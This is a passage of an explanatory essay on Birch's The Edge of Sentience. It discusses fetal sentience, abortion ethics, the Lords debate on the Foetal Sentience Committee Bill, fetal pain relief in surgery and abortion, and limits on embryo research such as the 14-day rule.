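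Other philosophers give sentience a much larger role. L. W. Sumner argued in *Abortion and Moral Theory* (1981) that moral standing begins with sentience, so that early abortion resembles contraception and late abortion resembles infanticide. Bonnie Steinbock argued in *Life Before Birth* (1992) that only beings with interests have moral standing and that nothing has interests before it is conscious.

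The legal scholars Sherry Colb and Michael Dorf set out a similar view about both fetuses and animals in their book *Beating Hearts*. Dorf (2017) explains in *Can Non-Sentient Entities Have Interests?* that they think a being that has never been sentient has no interests, so abortion cannot harm it. In their view, aborting a sentient fetus does harm it and is presumptively immoral. Colb and Dorf (2017) say women ought not to do this without a good reason, such as a substantial health risk. They also believe people have a duty to be vegan except in extreme circumstances, so Birch's point about pigs does not trouble them.

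Yet they conclude that the state should never force a woman to remain pregnant. They therefore agree with Birch about the law but not about morality. Birch moves between law and morality, since his worry about new evidence is about legal limits and Proposal 7 is about moral permissibility. A woman can have a right to do something that is wrong in her circumstances. Thomson made this point too, saying that it would be indecent to seek an abortion in the seventh month just to avoid postponing a trip abroad.

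For Colb and Dorf, the date when sentience begins affects how many abortions need a justification. In a March 2024 debate transcribed in Parallel Parliament's *Foetal Sentience Committee Bill [HL]* (2024), Lord Markham, then a health minister, told the House of Lords that 93 per cent of abortions took place by the end of the twelfth week and about 1 per cent at 20 weeks or later. Their moral objection could therefore apply to roughly 1 abortion in 100 if sentience begins at 20 weeks, or 7 in 100 if it begins just after 12.

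Opponents of abortion also criticize the sentience criterion. The Christian article *Does life begin only when the fetus becomes sentient?* argues that using this criterion confuses harm with hurt, since a being can be harmed without feeling it. A man whose relatives secretly cheat him out of an inheritance is worse off even if he never finds out. Colb and Dorf can answer that he already has interests because he is sentient, while an early fetus has never had any.

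Opponents of abortion often reply that a human being matters because of the kind of being it is, rather than what it can feel or do at a given age. On this view, an embryo is already a human being at an early stage of its life. Broadsheet's *First Among Equals*, another contribution to the Irish debate, challenged supporters of abortion to name a standard of basic moral worth that the unborn fail and the rest of us meet. Calum's Blog's *The ethics of foetal moral status* (2022) acknowledges that not all opponents reason in the same way. But those who hold this view think that abortion takes the life of someone with a right to it, whether at 6 weeks or at 20.

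People who believe that all human life is sacred can agree with Birch that fetal sentience and the permissibility of abortion are separate questions, and still oppose abortion. Birch treats their belief as reasonable when he discusses embryo research. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong note that this is an exception in a book whose principles otherwise focus on suffering. They also note that caution can mean protecting people's liberty until there is good evidence of harm. They do not apply this to abortion, but a supporter of abortion rights could use it to argue that the mere possibility of sentience is too weak a reason to restrict what a woman may do.

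### The Foetal Sentience Committee Bill

On 22 March 2024, five months before Birch's book came out, the House of Lords debated whether Britain should have an official committee on fetal sentience. The debate was the second reading of the Foetal Sentience Committee Bill, which Lord Moylan, a Conservative peer, had introduced in November 2023. A group of pro-life parliamentarians had already asked for a reappraisal of the subject in a report, Pro-Life APPG (2020), where they acknowledged that nobody is certain when a fetus can first feel pain.

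Moylan's bill would have required the government to appoint a committee to provide scientific expertise on fetal sentience and advise on "relevant policy and legislation". The committee would have published an annual report on its work. It could also have published scientific reports, to which the government would have had to respond. The bill itself would not have changed abortion law.

Moylan modelled his proposal on the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022, which created a similar committee for animals and recognised lobsters and crabs as sentient. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong link this change to an earlier report by Birch and colleagues. Moylan said he would be surprised if the minister wanted to deny a human fetus "the same esteem as a lobster". But it is still legal to kill and eat lobsters, so giving a fetus the same protection would require attention to its welfare without giving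 it a right to life.

Supporters of the bill also drew a comparison with the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986, which protects animal fetuses in experiments from a certain stage of gestation. Moylan put that stage at two-thirds of gestation and Baroness Lawlor at half. In a 40-week human pregnancy, those stages would be nearly 27 weeks and 20 weeks, so neither supports a line at 12 weeks. The comparison is stronger for abortions on grounds of serious disability, which British law allows up to birth, and a parliamentary supporter of the bill applied it to those abortions in The Critic.

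Moylan argued mainly that professional bodies disagree. He contrasted the Royal College's 28-week estimate with the British Association of Perinatal Medicine's statement that babies born at 22 weeks show physical responses to pain. A committee could bring such bodies together. Moylan insisted that the bill was not about abortion, and told its opponents that a right that depends on "blanking out developing scientific knowledge" is not very robust. Birch would agree with that last point, but concludes that defenders of abortion should base the right on something else.

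Moylan's allies were less careful to separate fetal sentience from abortion. Lord Alton recalled his 1988 attempt to lower the abortion limit to 18 weeks, said the case for doing so was now "even more compelling", and added that concerns about sentience and pain had influenced many European parliaments with lower limits. According to Right To Life UK's *Foetal Sentience Committee Bill passes Second Reading in the House of Lords*, Moylan himself said the committee would be relevant to abortion legislation, though not only to that.

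Opponents thought this was the bill's real purpose. Baroness Barker called it a "Trojan horse" and complained that the committee would have no duty to consider women's rights or health. Baroness Thornton said the Royal College already reviews the evidence, and that nobody asks for a government committee to do the same for heart disease or endometriosis. Baroness Kennedy connected the bill with American money for anti-abortion campaigns. This led to an angry exchange with Moylan, who objected to any suggestion that he had received such money.

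The government did not support the bill. Markham feared that arguments over the committee's members would politicise the committee, and he said that setting one up did not require legislation. He also noted that Britain's abortion limit depends on viability, not fetal awareness. Parliament could therefore accept that sentience begins at 12 weeks without undermining the legal reason for a 24-week limit. In that respect, British law already separates fetal sentience from the permissibility of abortion, although Birch thinks viability is the wrong replacement for sentience as the basis for a limit.

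The debate shows how hard this separation is to maintain in politics. Some supporters used sentience to argue for lower limits, and opponents treated an official inquiry into sentience as a threat to abortion. A purely scientific committee might not have reassured them. *Sentience and society*, a commentary on Birch's book, argues that his framework takes too little account of the values in science itself. For example, scientists have to decide how much evidence justifies telling Parliament that fetal pain is possible, and their answer may depend on whether they worry more about unnoticed suffering or about restrictions on women.

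The Lords gave the bill a second reading without a vote, as is their custom. Moylan told The Tablet (*Foetal sentience bill progresses in House of Lords*, 2024) that the private member's bills that succeed are normally unopposed. His bill went no further and lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in May 2024, before the general election. Birch does not mention the bill in his chapter on fetuses or in his discussion of them with 80,000 Hours.

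Published responses to the book have mostly concerned animals and AI. The journal *Animal Sentience* lists 21 commentaries alongside Birch's *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (2025), and only one, by the philosopher Claudia Passos-Ferreira, has fetuses in its title. Campaigners on either side of the abortion debate do not seem to have taken up Birch's position. Passos-Ferreira has said of claims about fetal consciousness in general that "whatever you claim about this, there are some moral implications" (*Science*, quoted in Mind Matters' *Researchers Ask*, 2025).

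Derbyshire and Bockmann show that researchers can keep the questions of fetal sentience and abortion separate. In *Reconsidering fetal pain* (2020), they say that they have "divergent views regarding the morality of abortion" but came together to examine the evidence. Mississippi nevertheless relied on the paper at the Supreme Court, where it defended a ban on most abortions after 15 weeks. The Court's 2022 decision in that case ended the constitutional right to abortion.

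## What does Birch propose for fetal surgery, abortion clinics and embryo research?

If a fetus is a sentience candidate, doctors have to ask which precautions would be proportionate, whatever the law on abortion allows. Birch starts with fetal surgery, where precautions are easiest to defend because even people who doubt that fetuses feel pain have other reasons to support them.

### Operating on a fetus

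Surgeons can repair some congenital defects before birth. In myelomeningocele, a severe form of spina bifida, part of the spinal cord protrudes through a gap in the spine. A surgeon can open the womb in mid-pregnancy and close the gap. During the operation, an anaesthetist can inject drugs into the fetus's muscle. In Proposal 9, Birch asks doctors to consider such injections whenever they operate on a fetus for its own benefit. He leaves each decision to the specialists and the mother, but wants the public to help set the general norms and the medical profession to publish data on what it does.

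His main argument comes from the anaesthesiologists Monica Hoagland and Debnath Chatterjee, and it doesn't depend on whether the fetus feels anything. From about 18 weeks, surgery provokes a stress response that can bring on premature labour. A sudden movement by the fetus can also obstruct delicate work.

The fetal stress response to invasive procedures can be large. *The fetal pain paradox* reports a 590 per cent rise in beta-endorphin, one of the body's own opioids, and a 183 per cent rise in the stress hormone cortisol. In one operation that began without fetal anaesthesia by mistake, the fetus's heart slowed, then recovered after the team gave adrenaline and an anaesthetic. Adrenaline speeds up the heart on its own, so we can't tell from this case how much the anaesthetic helped.

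The two medical reasons justify different drugs. A muscle relaxant like the one Jeffrey Lawson received is enough to keep a fetus still. Sceptics about fetal sentience therefore have only one medical reason to use opioids, which is to reduce the stress response. Researchers have measured that response from about 16 weeks. For an operation at 13 weeks, the argument for pain relief would have to rest on the possibility of sentience.

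It is hard to tell how often doctors give these drugs. Birch cites a 2013 review in which Bellieni and colleagues found that fewer than half of the published fetal operations included an attempt to relieve the fetus's pain directly. Yet Derbyshire and Bockmann (2020) wrote that they knew of no invasive procedure on a fetus, apart from abortion, done without anaesthesia or analgesia. Both statements could be true, because Bellieni's team counted drugs given directly to the fetus, while Derbyshire and Bockmann included anaesthetic that reaches it through the placenta.

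The fetus's pain relief therefore depends on how much of the mother's anaesthetic reaches it. Bellieni's team doubted that enough does, and Birch points out that a general anaesthetic given to the mother for a caesarean does not anaesthetise the baby. *Fetal Pain: Neurobiology, Clinical Practice, and Compassionate Care*, a recent narrative review, supports these doubts. Concentrations of the anaesthetic propofol are substantially lower in the fetus than in the mother, and very little of the morphine that doctors inject into the mother's spinal canal reaches the fetus.

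According to the same review, fetuses typically receive opioids and muscle relaxants by direct injection during open surgery. In smaller procedures, such as blood transfusions, this is becoming more common at hospitals that have adopted protocols for it. *Anesthetic practices and physiological foundations in fetal surgery* lists fetal anaesthesia for placing a drainage tube in the fetus's chest, but not for laser surgery on blood vessels in the placenta, where the surgeon does not touch the fetus. These accounts describe normal practice but do not count what hospitals did, so they do not meet Birch's request for data. *Anesthesia for fetal operative procedures*, a systematic review from 2022, found no standardised recommendations.

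Derbyshire and Bockmann mention that the drugs could harm the fetus's developing brain and circulation, and they think randomised trials are impractical because the operations are rare and vary so much. These risks are a good reason for Birch to ask only that doctors consider fetal anaesthesia.

### What should a doctor tell a woman who asks?

The medical argument for pain relief in fetal surgery does not apply to abortion. A fetus that will not survive cannot be harmed by the later effects of stress, and some methods of abortion deliberately induce labour. The remaining reason for pain relief is the chance that the fetus will suffer.

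Derbyshire and Bockmann think the chance of fetal pain matters more in abortion than in surgery. They argue that pain can be acceptable when doctors cause it in a good-faith attempt to save or improve the patient's life, but a fetus gets no such benefit from an abortion. They therefore think fetal pain might give abortion providers a reason to change what they do, but gives surgeons no reason to.

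Birch addresses only two questions here, what doctors should tell patients and who should set clinical norms. Neither arises in the great majority of abortions, which take place before 12 weeks.

In 2010 the Royal College suggested answers to questions women might ask about an abortion before 24 weeks. If a woman asked whether the fetus would feel pain, the suggested answer was "No, the fetus does not experience pain". If she asked whether the process would hurt the baby, the answer was again no, because "to be hurt, you need to feel pain". Birch thinks doctors would love to be able to give these answers, but that they hide the uncertainty from the patient.

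In its 2022 review, the College called pain before 28 weeks only unlikely, but still found "no basis for considering" fetal pain relief before an abortion in the first or second trimester. That conclusion does not follow, because an unlikely harm can still be a reason to consider a precaution, depending on how unlikely it is and what burdens the precaution would impose. The College might have argued that the chance of pain is too small to justify the risks to the woman, but Birch thinks experts should not make such judgements about proportionality alone.

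Birch proposes that doctors tell a woman who asks about fetal pain that it is a realistic possibility after 12 weeks, and that the question is very uncertain. They would also tell her that specialists generally think pain-relieving drugs reduce the risks in fetal surgery.

This is more honest than the 2010 answer, but it could mislead in the other direction. A patient might take "realistic possibility" to mean about 40 per cent, as on the government scale that Birch rejects. She might also infer from the remark about fetal surgery that the same benefits apply in an abortion. A doctor could avoid both problems by saying that most specialists think pain is unlikely at this stage, that some credible scientists disagree, and that pain relief during an abortion has uncertain benefits and some risks.

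Birch writes about informing patients who ask. Informing every patient would need a separate defence, because some women would find the information distressing and have no use for it.

### Testing pain relief in a second-trimester abortion

Derbyshire and Bockmann agree that it is reasonable to consider fetal pain relief in later abortions, but they disagree about whether it should be standard. One would leave the decision to the woman and her clinical team, who can take into account the method, the age of the fetus and their own consciences. The other sees abortion as inherently violent and wants fetal analgesia and anaesthesia to be standard in the second trimester, especially after 18 weeks. They do not say who holds which view.

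Birch does not apply his four tests to this dispute, but they help to distinguish the options. The test of permissibility in principle separates offering pain relief from requiring it. Giving a drug to a woman who has agreed to it violates no absolute right. Requiring her to accept it in order to have an abortion is much harder to defend, particularly for someone who, like Birch, bases the right to abortion on bodily autonomy.

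Adequacy depends on whether the drug would work. Drugs given to the mother may not reach the fetus in sufficient amounts, and injecting the fetus directly may itself hurt. Derbyshire and Bockmann add that the drug might burn as it spreads. Before about 16 weeks, doctors also have no well-documented stress response they could use to check whether the drug was working.

Whether pain relief is reasonably necessary depends on the method of abortion:

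- Some doctors first stop the fetus's heart with an injection. Any pain is then limited to the period of that injection, and a second injection for pain relief might add as much as it removed.
- In a medical abortion without that injection, drugs bring on labour. Derbyshire and Bockmann think the pressure on the fetus is probably no greater than in a normal birth at full term.
- In a dilatation and evacuation, the doctor widens the cervix and removes the fetus in pieces with forceps. If it is still alive, it may undergo repeated injuries before it dies.

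The case for fetal pain relief is strongest in a dilatation and evacuation on a living fetus, and a rule covering every second-trimester abortion would be broader than necessary. Even in the strongest case, a panel would have to weigh pain relief against new medical risks to the woman and any distress that being offered it might cause her.

Doctors often give pain relief to fetuses of the same age during surgery, so consistency supports offering it in an abortion. But they have medical reasons that do not apply to abortion, and nobody gives a baby pain relief for the pressure of an ordinary birth. A panel could reasonably conclude that doctors should offer pain relief for some later surgical abortions but not others. It would have less reason to extend the offer to abortions as early as 12 weeks, when the evidence of sentience is weakest and nobody could check the drug's effect.

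### Liberty and the citizens' assembly

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong draw their point about caution and liberty from John Stuart Mill, who held that society may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others. Mill's principle would protect very little freedom if speculative harms counted, since Catholics could ban other forms of worship by claiming to be harmed by them. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong therefore read Mill as putting the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom, while Birch puts it on those who risk harming a being that might be sentient. They see no reason why caution about restricting freedom or caution about causing harm should always take priority.

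For abortion, this objection is a strong argument against compulsory fetal anaesthesia, which would put a drug into a woman's body to prevent a harm that may not exist. It is a much weaker argument against offering her anaesthesia that she can refuse. In Proposal 10, Birch says only that pain relief may be appropriate "in some cases", so he can accept most of the objection. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong suspect he would accept it, since a severe restriction of liberty might fail his proportionality test anyway.

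Birch would normally give such questions to a citizens' panel, but he is "very unsure" how to do so here, because about half the population will never face the choice. A panel of women only would solve that problem but might lack public authority. The Irish citizens' assembly of 2016–17, which recommended more liberal abortion laws, was balanced between men and women. Birch thinks its resemblance to the population may have been crucial to public acceptance of its proposals.

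As a compromise, he suggests an assembly with two equal halves, one drawn at random from women and the other from the whole population. In an assembly of 150, the first half would have 75 women and the second about 37 or 38, so roughly three-quarters of the members would be women. Men would still have a voice but could not easily dominate.

This design leaves open who informs the members. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong worry that experts would control a panel's decisions by framing the science and choosing the options. If the Royal College briefed the assembly, members might hear that there was no basis for considering pain relief. The assembly would need to hear from scientists on both sides of the dispute about the cortex and from women who have had later abortions.

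### The Warnock Committee and the 14-day rule

Public authorities have been far more cautious about embryos in laboratories. In the late 1970s, in vitro fertilisation allowed scientists to keep human embryos alive outside the body, and governments had to decide whether researchers could use them. In 1984 a British committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended allowing research until the end of the fourteenth day after fertilisation. Parliament adopted the limit in 1990. According to Britain's fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), the law requires research to stop at 14 days or when the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first.

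The primitive streak is a temporary structure that gives the embryo a head end and a foot end. The Warnock Committee dated it to about day 15 and noted that an embryo cannot normally split into identical twins after it appears. The committee concluded that the streak marks the start of "individual development". Birch reconstructs the argument in four steps:

1. An embryo has moral status exactly when it could be the first stage of an individual human being.
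2. Identical twins do not exist as individuals before the embryo splits.
3. Every individual begins at the same stage of development, with or without a twin.
4. An embryo therefore has moral status only once it is past the stage at which twinning can occur.

Birch finds all three premises doubtful. Moral status might not depend on being the first stage of an individual. Twins might both exist from conception and share the same cells until they separate. An embryo that never splits might become an individual earlier than one that does. In 1979, an American committee had already chosen 14 days for a different reason, which was that implantation in the womb would normally be complete by then. He suspects that the Warnock Committee settled on a compromise its members could accept and found a principle to justify it afterwards.

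Warnock's later remarks partly support this. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes her explanation that regulation needed a clear limit and "everyone can count up to 14". But she denied that the committee had picked the number at random.

The fourteen-day rule can work well even if the argument for it is poor. *Bright-Line Policy and the Future of the Fourteen-Day Rule* (2025) treats the rule as a notable success and credits its clarity and stability with winning public trust. Birch replies that it lasted because it stopped almost nobody, since scientists could not keep embryos alive for that long until 2016. Calls for a later limit began soon afterwards. Both explanations may be partly right, because a clear rule can reassure the public before it constrains any scientist, but the compromise was not really tested until researchers had something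 to gain by breaking the rule.

### When would sentience matter for an embryo?

The Warnock Committee also considered a limit based on pain. The neural tube, from which the brain and spinal cord develop, begins to close 22 to 23 days after fertilisation. Supporters of this limit proposed stopping research a few days earlier to rule out any possibility of pain. Birch finds this caution striking, since many surgeons at the time doubted that even newborn babies felt pain.

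Birch also thinks it goes too far. At 22 days an embryo has no brainstem, superior colliculus or periaqueductal grey, and shows no recognisable stress response or nociception. No credible theory treats a closing neural tube as sufficient for feeling. Taking such a remote possibility seriously would also mean reconsidering whether to take organs from brain-dead donors whose spinal cords still work.

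Birch's line of 12 weeks' gestation is about 70 days after fertilisation. That is five times the current 14-day limit on embryo research and far longer than laboratories can culture embryos. In Proposal 11, he says a much later limit would be proportionate if the only aim were to avoid research on sentience candidates.

Birch does not recommend a later limit on embryo research, because sentience is not the only concern. Many people object to the research because they believe all human life is sacred. He also worries that a series of small extensions, each too minor to provoke opposition, could add up to a change that society would have rejected if it had been proposed all at once. He therefore wants an open debate about how far research should eventually go, with a fair hearing for those who oppose any extension.

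### From 14 days to 30?

Pressure to extend the research limit has grown since Birch's book came out. The HFEA recommended changing the law in 2024, and PET's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reports that the change would help scientists study miscarriage and genetic conditions. Briefly's *Human embryo research*, in a summary of the case for 28 days, describes the closed neural tube as a visible cut-off and places the extra research before "neurons and sensations arise". Like the primitive streak, the closed tube is a useful cut-off mainly because scientists can see it. By Birch's criteria, its closure doesn't bring sentience closer in a way that matters for policy.

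On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body, recommended a limit of 30 days, though the recommendation does not itself change the law. Thirty days is still less than half of Birch's 70 days, so anyone who opposes the 30-day limit must appeal to something other than sentience.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics had consulted the public in a way that resembles Birch's proposals. Its *Citizens’ Summit to explore public views on future of the ‘14-day rule’* (2026) announced that members of the public would learn about the rule and deliberate on options for regulating research. About 110 people took part. Norah Fogarty of King's College London, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, welcomed the effort to involve the public and said that the dialogues had deliberately included under-represented groups.

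Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics at the University of Oslo, was more critical in the same collection of responses. She objected that the public had heard about the benefits of longer research from scientists, who stand to gain from it and whose earlier promises about embryo research now look exaggerated. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong identify the same difficulty in citizens' panels. It is a reason to ask how well the participants could test the scientists' claims, though it does not show that they were wrong to support an extension.

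Proposals about embryo models address sentience more explicitly. Scientists grow these models from stem cells to imitate some features of an embryo. In PET's *Futureproofing ethical SCBEM innovation*, the Nuffield Council recommends safeguards against developing models that can feel pain or have awareness, if that ever becomes possible. It also wants the law to distinguish models from embryos and to prevent anyone from transferring a model into a womb.

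These recommendations leave open how a regulator would recognise an embryo model that could feel. One option is to adapt Birch's test for laboratory-grown brain tissue. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong report that he counts such tissue as a sentience candidate if it has a working brainstem or an artificial equivalent. The limit for embryo models would then depend on what has developed in them rather than on their age, since a model may not develop at the same pace as an embryo.
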